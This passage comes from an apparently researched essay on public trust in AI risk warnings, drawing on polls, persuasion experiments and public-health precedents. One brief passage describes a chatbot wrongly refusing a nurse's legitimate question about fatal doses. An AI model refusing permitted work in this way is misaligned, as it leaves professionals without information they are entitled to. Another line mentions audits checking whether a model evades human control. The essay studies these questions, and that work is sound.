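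Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 in the disclaimer group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The cards about health lowered trust more than the general ones did. Explaining why models make mistakes had no clear additional effect. The cards also did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85, against 3.97 in the disclaimer group, a difference that could be due to chance.

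The fall in trust may have been a correction. In the disclaimer group, the people who knew least about AI trusted it most and were most confident about when to use it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of people who knew more. But the researchers measured knowledge with only two questions, and well-informed people don't necessarily trust AI the right amount.

A survey could record the same fall in trust whether safety messaging has damaged users' trust or improved their judgement. In an invented example, a chatbot gets 90 of 100 health questions right, and a user who once accepted every answer now rejects 20 of them. If she rejects answers at random, she will reject about 18 correct answers and only 2 wrong ones. If she has learned which questions chatbots handle badly, she might reject 9 wrong answers and 11 correct ones.

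Zhou and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, because they asked how confident people felt and didn't check whether their decisions were sound. After reading the cards, people leaned less towards chatbots and more towards search engines for medical questions and help with disabilities, but not for companionship, which suggests they didn't simply turn against AI. But in many of the written comments, people resolved to "verify" information without saying how, and one participant concluded that AI could not be trusted at all. A card would be more useful if it named the kind of question to take to a pharmacist. The trial also measured trust in chatbots and not in whoever wrote the cards, so it can't show whether warning people about a product makes them trust the warner less.

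### The fear that the public will panic

Officials have often held back bad news because they expected people to panic. In March 2020 Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had played down the coronavirus because "I don't want to create a panic". Sociologists who study disasters have found little evidence that people react this way.

Lee Clarke reviewed this research in a 2002 article, *Panic: Myth or Reality?*, and concluded that people rarely lose control, even in great danger. They usually stay with family and friends, remain polite and help strangers. The psychologist John Drury and his colleagues collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London bombings and found many more descriptions of people helping each other than of selfish behavior. Clarke and Caron Chess later argued that officials are the ones who tend to panic, and that their fear of the public can lead them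 to withhold information people need.

People can overreact without panicking. After the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. Officials therefore have better grounds for worrying about crowded roads or empty shelves than about hysteria. They can explain those problems openly, whereas an official who thinks the public is hysterical has a reason to keep quiet.

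Reassurance can also backfire. In the early 1990s, British ministers insisted that beef was safe despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. The official inquiry found that ministers had believed the risk was remote and had not lied, but had campaigned to reassure the public because they were so anxious to prevent an overreaction. It concluded that the public felt betrayed by the 1996 announcement and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

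Disaster research mostly concerns immediate physical danger, so it may not predict how people would respond to a slow and disputed threat from AI. The people who worry most about that threat also kept the public at a distance for years, apparently for strategic reasons rather than fear of panic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field "excluded the public by design" because researchers and executives thought private meetings with policymakers worked better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, mostly on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Advocates have since started addressing the public directly. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Insiders may have had good reasons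 to start with experts, but the public could fairly ask why people who thought a catastrophe was possible took so long to tell them.

### The mask advice of 2020

In late February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted that people should stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but that shortages would put health workers at risk. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out in the New York Times that March that these claims conflicted, since people would ask why health workers needed something that didn't work. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings. In June Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, explained that health officials had been concerned that masks were in short supply.

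Many people now remember this as a lie told for a good cause, which is only partly fair. Scientists didn't yet know how often people without symptoms spread the virus, and they had little evidence on cloth masks. But some officials turned weak evidence that masks worked into a confident claim that they didn't, when a shortage gave them another reason to discourage people from buying them. They could have truthfully said that masks might help, but that there weren't enough and nurses needed them first. That would have asked people for a sacrifice instead of trying to manage their beliefs.

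Fauci later adjusted another message to suit his audience. In December 2020 he told the New York Times that he had gradually raised his public estimate of how many Americans needed immunity to stop the virus, partly because of new evidence and partly because polls showed that more people were willing to be vaccinated. An AI researcher would be doing something similar if they privately put the chance of catastrophe at 30% but said 5% in public to avoid sounding extreme.

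No survey can isolate how much the reversal in mask advice reduced public trust. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information on the virus fell from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. Trust in Fauci fell from 78% to 68% overall, but it dropped from 77% to 48% among Republicans and rose slightly among Democrats. Both groups had heard the same advice about masks, so party politics must explain much of the change. In a national survey from February 2022, Gillian SteelFisher and her colleagues found that people with less trust in health agencies mostly blamed political influence and inconsistent recommendations. The reversal on masks was one of many inconsistencies.

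### Should campaigners lead with what they fear most?

People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether to campaign on that fear. Some would campaign first on jobs and children, the themes that did best in the Seismic Foundation's test. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that pressure over harms in these areas can lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. After a chatbot is linked to a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require independent audits and safety tests before release, impose liability for harm, and protect whistleblowers. Testers and auditors could then also check whether a model helps people build weapons or evades human control. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and other issues.

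In *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a tech founder cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The act followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at age 14 after seeing content about suicide and self-harm on social media. His campaign helped shift public attention from individual posts to platform design. The act covers far more than self-harm. Ministers can add priority offences without a new act of Parliament, and the government has extended the law to AI chatbots. The founder thinks the act has survived heavy opposition because voters in every party care about children's safety.

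This side can also say that it respects its audience more. Parents are entitled to worry about their children before they worry about humanity, and someone who talks to them about a real danger to children isn't deceiving them. But popular rules may miss the larger danger. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could achieve age limits on chatbots and nothing more. Retraining might help people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't prevent an AI system from attacking a power grid. Jobs also may not be the best theme everywhere. In the British trial that the founder describes, AI's environmental harms scored highest, at 100, while job losses scored 58.

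Nate Soares argues the other side in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say much more plainly that AI could cause extinction and to demand stronger rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Soares quotes national politicians who said AI regulation would benefit China or established companies, and takes this as a sign that they hadn't understood the real concern. He asks why people who truly believed that everyone might die would request annual reports, and writes that "people can often tell when you're being fishy."

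One of the bill's drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views. He also cites the response to the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five praised it strongly. He acknowledges that many politicians and most people working in AI declined to comment, so the praise comes from a selected group.

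Briefings with lawmakers provide a somewhat better test. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 backed a campaign that openly names extinction risk and calls for binding regulation. This is good evidence that campaigners can be candid with politicians without putting them off, but it doesn't show that candour works better than a milder approach, because ControlAI had no comparison group and politicians who agree to a briefing may already be sympathetic. Backing a campaign is also easier than voting for a law that powerful companies oppose.

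The research on candour gives Soares limited support. The carbon-capture experiments suggested that people distrust a speaker who seems to be hiding a motive, but the largest replication found no such effect. In the vaccine trials, openness raised trust but somewhat reduced acceptance. Neither finding shows that people can sense an unstated fear of extinction behind a campaign about children.

They don't need to sense it, however, because the strategy is public. Trippenbach and colleagues published a paper explaining how everyday harms could help bring about rules against catastrophe, in which they write that campaigners "don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones". A parent who joined a campaign after losing a child might feel used if she read that sentence, and an industry lobbyist would be glad to show it to her. In her 1978 book *Lying*, the philosopher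 Sissela Bok proposed testing a deception by asking whether one could defend it openly to reasonable people, including those it affects. A campaign on children's safety passes easily if its organisers also say that they fear worse harms and explain why the same rules would help with both, but it does much less well if they hide that fear until their supporters are committed.

The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. A campaigner can begin with children and still be candid, as the narrative from the 2026 focus groups did by moving from current harms to future catastrophe. Soares says he wants courage in content, not tone, and accepts that arrogance can put people off. A commenter on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, the version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that a plain statement of belief leaves listeners free to disagree, whereas "we can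 all agree" assumes their consent. That fits the research on reactance. "I think this could kill us, and here is why" is more alarming than "we must all support sensible safeguards", but less directive.

### When do people accept protection?

People often accept limits on their freedom without much resentment when those limits prevent harm to others. In another experiment, with 1,719 people, Krpan and Dolan asked participants how much their choices about COVID-19 could affect society. Compared with the recommendations alone, a command raised the feeling of threat by about 2.75 points on the seven-point scale among people who saw no effect, and by an estimated 1.9 points among those who saw a great effect. Concern for others weakened the reaction but didn't remove it. For AI, this suggests that a chatbot should say whom a refusal protects. "I won't help with this because it could be used to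 poison people" appeals to the user's concern for others, whereas an adult told "this is for your safety" may reply that their safety is their own business.

Children are the other widely accepted exception. In 2013 Stephanie Diepeveen and her colleagues reviewed 200 studies of public attitudes to health policy and found more support for measures aimed at young people than for most measures aimed at adults. But AI companies can't make an exception for children without finding out which users are children. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages and give the version for teenagers to anyone whose age it was unsure of. Some adults would then have to show identification to use the normal version, so a rule meant to avoid paternalism towards adults would reduce the privacy of some of them.

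Protection is easier to accept when people are given the real reasons for it. In Zheng's study, refusals that came with an explanation seemed more transparent than flat ones, and a shortage of masks would have been a good reason to ask people not to buy them. Timing matters too. Kristin Laurin and her colleagues reported in 2012 that people tended to resist a restriction, such as a lower speed limit, when they thought it might still be avoided, but to accept it when they thought it was certain. Most AI safety rules are still proposals, so advocates are asking people to accept them when resistance is likely to be greatest.

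Giving people a way to object also helps, because some protective decisions will be wrong. A nurse who asks a chatbot about fatal doses may need the answer to keep a patient alive. If the chatbot refuses, she should be able to explain her work, get a second decision and report the mistake to someone who can change the rule. Malicious users will lie about their reasons, so a company can't accept every explanation, but it could require proof for the most dangerous requests and publish how often it reverses its refusals. When governments make the rules, the public as a whole needs a say before they take effect.

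## Does distrust of those who warn weaken support for AI safety rules?

Distrust of AI executives hasn't stopped Americans from wanting rules for their companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, found three large majorities in a national poll of adults:

- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
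- 74% had "not so much" trust in the leaders of AI companies, or none at all.
- 86% supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development down.

Since 74% and 86% add up to 160%, at least 60% of Americans must both distrust the leaders and support the standards. By the same reasoning, at least a third hold all three views, much as Greer does.

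But the heads of AI companies issue warnings and would also have to obey the rules. Someone who distrusts a company has a reason to want it supervised, so such distrust can raise support for rules. Distrust of a scientist or campaigner who proposes a rule might lower support, but the Quinnipiac question can't show whether it does.

### Whom do people distrust?

Other pollsters have asked about companies, governments and political parties. The main American results of 2026 come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

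| Poll | Date and sample | Whom people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Pew Research Center | The same | The US government, to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or no confidence |
| Gallup | 2026, US adults | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% had "a lot" or "some" trust |
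| Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The two main parties, to handle AI well | 39% trusted neither |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September, US adults | Leaders of AI companies | 24% had "a lot" or "some" trust |

The questions are worded too differently for the rows to show a trend. Gallup's "businesses" include banks and shops that use AI, while Quinnipiac asked about a few famous executives. Still, more people lacked confidence in the government than in the companies it would regulate, which complicates the case for government regulation.

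The closest thing to a measure of trust in experts who warn about AI comes from surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare AI scientists with scientists in general. In February 2025, 1,716 American adults rated both groups from 1 to 5. AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, close to the 3.91 for scientists in general, but only 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56. Their lowest score, 2.33, was on an item about unintended consequences.

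So the public's doubts about AI scientists mostly concern integrity and prudence. But respondents asked about "AI scientists" may think of the people building the technology, those warning about it, or someone like Hinton who has done both. The low score for unintended consequences suggests that many were thinking of the builders.

British opinion looks similar. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies.

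People can dislike an industry and still believe its bad news. Nearly six in ten people in a British study published in May, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In the United States, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that most people in a Politico poll believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Twelve days later, Quinnipiac reported that three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in those leaders. Trust asymmetry would predict this pattern when a company gives bad news about its own product.

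### Did the warnings cause the distrust?

The timing doesn't suggest that they did, at least not on their own. An earlier edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the September poll asked the same thing:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
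|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |

Opinion worsened by 11 points in the year before March 2026 and then hardly changed, although Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the attack on Hugging Face all happened between the last two polls. The two-point drop between those polls is within the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error. This doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, because people might have become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their own daily lives worse. The March poll also found that 80% were concerned about AI, but that question didn't mention human survival, so it can't be a baseline for September's 73%.

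Trust in companies doesn't follow the warnings closely either. Gallup's figure for businesses rose for two years after 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, then slipped from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Pew found that 59% lacked confidence in companies in both 2024 and 2026. Even before ChatGPT existed, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), based on a survey of 2,000 Americans, found only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and other institutions to manage AI in the public interest. The warnings since 2023 can't have created that earlier distrust, though they may have helped sustain it.

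Similar results from different pollsters can also mislead. Pew found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. This doesn't show that September's warnings had no effect, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. Without those people, Pew's figure would have been 75%. We can't tell whether opinion rose, fell or stayed the same.

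Even a sharp change in September would have had several possible causes:

- **Jobs.** The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that worry over job losses was still growing.
- **Data centres.** In March, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use. These people have a grievance against AI companies that has nothing to do with rogue machines.
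- **The record of technology firms.** In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 83% of Americans were concerned about its effect on personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle American charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. Someone who remembers that doesn't need Amodei to tell them that a technology company might put profit first.

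The causes are also hard to separate. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is itself a warning, so distrust that pollsters attribute to fear of unemployment may be an effect of that warning. To tell them apart, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a warning and compare those who had heard it with similar people who hadn't. Many people probably don't hear such warnings. In Engagious's August 2026 focus groups, most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, one of the summer's biggest AI safety stories.

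### How distrust can push in both directions

A safety rule lets people rely on a regulator instead of a company. Diners who doubt a restaurant's hygiene will want inspections, but they will see little point in them if they think the inspectors take bribes. Distrust of companies should therefore increase support for rules, and distrust of the government should reduce it.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found this pattern in a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They measured support for slowing AI down and for banning its most advanced forms, such as AI smarter than humans. They then calculated how much support changed, in standard deviations, when trust or perceived risk was one standard deviation higher and the other things they measured stayed the same:

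| One standard deviation more | Slowdown | Ban | Slowdown, with risk included | Ban, with risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | +0.49 | +0.59 |

The first two rows nearly cancel out for someone who distrusts both government and companies. If her trust in each is one standard deviation below average and her trust in the technology is average, her predicted support in the first two columns is 0.04 standard deviations above average for a slowdown (0.27 − 0.23) and 0.09 below average for a ban (0.11 − 0.20). Both differences are tiny, so general cynicism may have little effect on overall support for rules, while distrust aimed only at the companies raises it.

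When Bullock and colleagues asked people directly how much they trusted governments, those with more trust were less supportive of a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). People who trust governments tend to trust AI companies too, and trust in companies goes with less support for rules. Trust in government went with more support only when the researchers compared people with similar trust in companies and AI, and the link was weak (0.09 for a slowdown). The larger figure of 0.23 comes from an index in which two of the three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. So believing that regulation would work may matter more than trusting the government in general.

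In Bullock and colleagues' survey, perceived risk predicted support much better than any kind of trust did. If this link is causal, someone who convinces people that AI is dangerous could lose some of their trust and still increase support for rules. The survey can't establish that, because the researchers questioned people only once. Someone who already wants to restrict technology companies may rate AI as riskier for that reason. The researchers also measured trust only in companies and governments, not in independent scientists or campaign groups.

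A German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looks more closely at how fear leads to support for rules. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023 using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join the answers to different questions. Each answer's probability depends directly only on the answers with arrows leading into it. One path in the network runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable, through people's opinion of the European Union's planned AI law, to whether they want legal requirements for AI at all.

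Fear made a large difference to people's views of the EU's law but almost none to their support for legal requirements. Of those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the law was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Following the network's probabilities from fear through views of the law gives about 91% support for legal requirements among the most fearful and 88% among the least. Even among people who thought the law was too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

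This suggests that frightening people about AI won't do much to persuade them that it should be regulated, because they already agree. It might make them want stricter rules. But researchers partly choose the direction of the arrows in such a network, and people may fear AI more because they think the law is weak. The survey included no question about trust.

Engagious reached a similar conclusion in its American focus groups. Participants supported six specific safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The researchers first argued that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei had issued warnings, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering. The evidence is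 only suggestive because the researchers also changed other parts of the script, but it fits the idea that distrust of a warner weakens belief in the warning more than support for the rule.

Distrust of government came up too. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they disliked bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

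Support that survives distrust may still be too weak to get a law passed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues higher. Pollsters also usually describe a rule without naming its author or giving the case against it, both of which opponents will supply in a real campaign.

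### The backlash of autumn 2026

By the end of September, the warnings had become a political dispute. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI leaders wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump pushed back because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. Someone can share this objection to the policy and still think that the danger is real and that Amodei is honest.

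Other attacks targeted the people behind the proposals. Trump's use of the word "hoax" that autumn implied deliberate deception. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei outlined a plan for legislation in November 2026, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

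Regulatory capture means that a law or agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because companies care far more about the details of a rule than the public does. The textbook case is American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states from 1938 to 1978 and let in no new major carriers.

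The charge is therefore serious, and it doesn't come only from the right. Greer's group shares the worry, but she wants strict regulation, so she and Sacks draw opposite conclusions from it. If the worry is that Anthropic will write the rules, one answer is to have no rules, and another is to have somebody else write them. The 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported "independent" standards, which sounds more like the second answer.

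Critics also attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Some of its wealthiest supporters became convinced that AI could end humanity, and paid for much of the early research and lobbying on that risk. Politico reported in October 2023 that one of these funders, Open Philanthropy, was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The movement's reputation had already suffered in 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year.

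Voters can reasonably ask who pays the people advising their representatives, including advisers who oppose AI safety rules. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political network that started with more than $100 million to fight AI regulation it considered too strict. If support from rich donors makes a policy illegitimate, that applies to having no rules as well as to having strict ones.

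The title of Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* raises the question of who spreads an accusation. Tracing this can help, but it can't settle whether the accusation is true, just as an executive's shares can't settle whether AI is dangerous.

The president's opposition didn't seem to have won over the public by late September. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that his approach was to let companies "do whatever they want". But the poll came early in the backlash, and people usually need time to learn their party's position.

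### Is fear of AI becoming partisan?

Americans' concern that AI will end humanity appears to be splitting along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

Until recently, AI was unusual in how little it divided people. Walter and colleagues found that political ideology explained 31% of the variation in Americans' views of climate science in 2023, but only 2% of the variation in their views of AI science in February 2025. Clearer Thinking also found no statistically significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. Unless differences in question wording explain the change, much of the divide opened in less than a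 year.

All of the increase in concern in YouGov's trend came from liberals. Conservatives' concern stayed the same, whereas a backlash against the warnings should have lowered it. Conservatives might also have become more worried if their president had not opposed a slowdown, but the poll can't show whether they would have. Some people may also have changed how they describe their politics since 2023.

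Democrats have also become warier of the companies and the government, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

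The total for companies was 59% in both years, even though the parties moved apart. The parties reversed on government because Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, and people trust the government more when their own side runs it. Trust in an AI regulator would probably swing the same way after each election if the president controlled it closely. This is a practical argument for giving the job to a body with some independence, or for writing the main requirements into law.

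Partisans differ widely on how serious the danger from AI is, but much less on what to do about it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In AP-NORC's poll the same month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, as did about eight in ten adults. Cremaschi and colleagues compared voters directly in Germany and found that 94% of people on the left and 88% on the right wanted legal requirements.

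Tech Brew (2025) describes a growing split among Republicans between populists and allies of Silicon Valley, and reports that 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited states' ability to regulate AI. The conservative men in Engagious's focus groups who worried that American rules would not bind China mostly supported a binding international agreement, so they were asking for broader rules rather than dismissing the danger as fake.

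The greater threat is that opinions about AI come to signal party membership, as Kahan and colleagues think has happened with climate change. A Republican who wants safety tests might then keep quiet to avoid sounding like a Democrat. People who warn about AI could unintentionally speed this up. If liberals find warnings from AI executives convincing and conservatives don't, every new open letter from the industry might widen the gap between them.

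### Which complaints are about the rules, and which are about their authors?

Linking a law to a person or company can change how people see it. In September 2013, CNBC asked half the people in a poll about "Obamacare" and the other half about the "Affordable Care Act", the official name of the same law. 46% opposed "Obamacare" and 29% supported it, while 37% opposed the "Affordable Care Act" and 22% supported it. Part of the difference arose because fewer people recognised the official name. Still, the president's name raised both opposition and support, which is how an issue becomes polarised. Calling a safety law "Anthropic's bill" might polarise opinion in the same way, even if most people would otherwise accept the law.

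The complaints of autumn 2026 differ in what could answer them:

| Complaint | What it concerns | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule will help China | The rule | An agreement that also binds China, or evidence that the rule costs little time |
| The rule will crush small companies | The rule | Exemptions for small developers |
| Officials won't enforce it | The rule | Funding, expert staff and published inspections |
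| AI executives wrote it to suit themselves | Both | Open drafting, and a check on who bears the costs |
| Effective altruists paid for it | The authors | Disclosure of funding, and support from unrelated groups |
| Nobody asked the public | The authors | A real say before the decision |

A complaint about a rule can be tested. For example, anyone can check whether a law spares small developers the cost of audits, and lawmakers can fix one that doesn't without establishing anyone's hidden motives.

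Complaints about competition with China will probably last, because each strong Chinese model will seem to confirm them. So will complaints about weak enforcement, which will seem to be confirmed each time a company that passed its inspection has an incident. The accusation about effective altruism seems more likely to fade. Few voters are likely to remember who funded a congressional fellow in 2023 if the law has since won the support of unions, churches and parents' groups. But the accusation would return quickly if the law did visible harm and people looked for someone to blame.

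Accusations of regulatory capture may or may not weaken support for AI safety rules. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares in 1978, after economists and politicians in both parties had concluded that it protected airlines from competition. It kept the safety rules, which a separate agency enforced and whose purpose travellers could understand. Companies had influenced both systems, but the rules that lasted also protected people outside the industry.

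The complaint that nobody asked the public is the hardest to answer later, because people can't be given a say in a decision that has already been made. Experience with a good rule can at least show that critics were wrong about its costs. Most Americans already want the safety standards that many people who warn about AI propose, so asking the public first would carry less political risk than it might seem to, and opponents could no longer truthfully say that the public wasn't consulted.

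## Does public engagement build trust and legitimacy?

Consulting the public before making a rule addresses the complaint that they weren't asked, but it may not lead them to trust the people consulting them. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute demanded "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence, without explaining how the public would give it. Governments have sought consent for other contested technologies through meetings, debates and citizens' panels, and the results show that consultation can also make things worse.

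### Why losers accept some decisions

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that people judge authorities largely by how they make decisions. For his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and about 800 of them again a year later. People who felt fairly treated saw the authorities as more legitimate, even if they had lost their case. Fair treatment, which researchers call procedural fairness, meant that officials let people tell their side, stayed neutral, showed respect and seemed to mean well.

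A chance to speak, or "voice", might matter because it could change the decision or because it shows people that they count. Terwel describes a 1990 experiment in which Allan Lind and his colleagues separated these two explanations. Some participants gave their opinion before an authority decided, some only afterwards, and some never. Those who spoke beforehand rated the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer change the decision, still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

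This suggests that an authority could gain by letting people talk and then ignoring them, but doing so appears to backfire when people can see that a selfish decision-maker took no notice. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) recounts an experiment in which someone divided $20, kept $17 and gave the participant $3. Participants who had been able to say something beforehand thought the division less fair than those who had stayed silent.

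### The carbon storage experiments

Hardly anyone will ever speak to a government about AI in person. Most people will only hear that somebody else did. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) tested whether that is enough, again using carbon capture and storage. Students at Leiden University read about a board that would advise the Dutch government on the technology. They learned whom the board had consulted, rated its trustworthiness, and then learned whether it had advised for or against. Terwel's dissertation gives the results of the first two experiments:

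| Students | Whom the board consulted | Trust in the board (1 to 7) | Acceptance of its advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Environmental groups and industry | 4.71 | 5.62 |
| | Neither | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 80 | Environmental groups and industry | 4.55 | 5.54 |
| | Environmental groups only | 3.72 | 4.59 |
| | Industry only | 3.52 | 4.54 |

In the first experiment, consulting both sides raised trust by about 0.8 standard deviations, whatever the board then advised. Dutch people trusted environmental groups more than companies, yet a board that heard only environmental groups earned hardly more trust than one that heard only industry. A government that consulted only safety researchers about AI might likewise look biased, even to people who like the researchers.

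In the third experiment, half of 83 students read about carbon storage and the other half read about the Dutch climate. The board then consulted both interest groups, and either did or didn't survey a sample of the Dutch public. The students knew they were not in the sample. Among those who read about carbon storage, trust averaged 5.26 when the board surveyed the public and 4.18 when it didn't. Among the others, the survey made almost no difference (5.10 against 4.98).

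The least trusting students were therefore those who understood the technology and learned that the public would have no say in it. Contrary to the deficit model, information alone did not raise trust, and it lowered trust when the public had no say. Campaigners who teach people about AI risk but want experts to make the decisions could likewise leave people informed but without a say.

The participants were small groups of students judging an imaginary board, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. The larger Norwegian replication did not reproduce the Dutch greenwashing finding, which came from similarly small groups.

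### Do people accept a decision because a citizens' panel advised on it?

A mini-public is a group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. Two larger experiments tested how such a panel affects people who weren't on it.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Because people who get the outcome they want seldom mind how it was decided, all the participants then read that the decision had gone against their wishes. Some read that no panel had advised on it, some that a citizens' assembly had recommended it, and others that an assembly had recommended what they wanted but been overruled.

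Van Dijk and Lefevere gave 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, an invented newspaper story. In some versions, the government asked 50 randomly selected citizens how to spend €10 million on transport, then adopted both, one or neither of their two recommendations. In others, the government decided without a panel. The table shows how the panel changed people's ratings, compared with a decision made without one:

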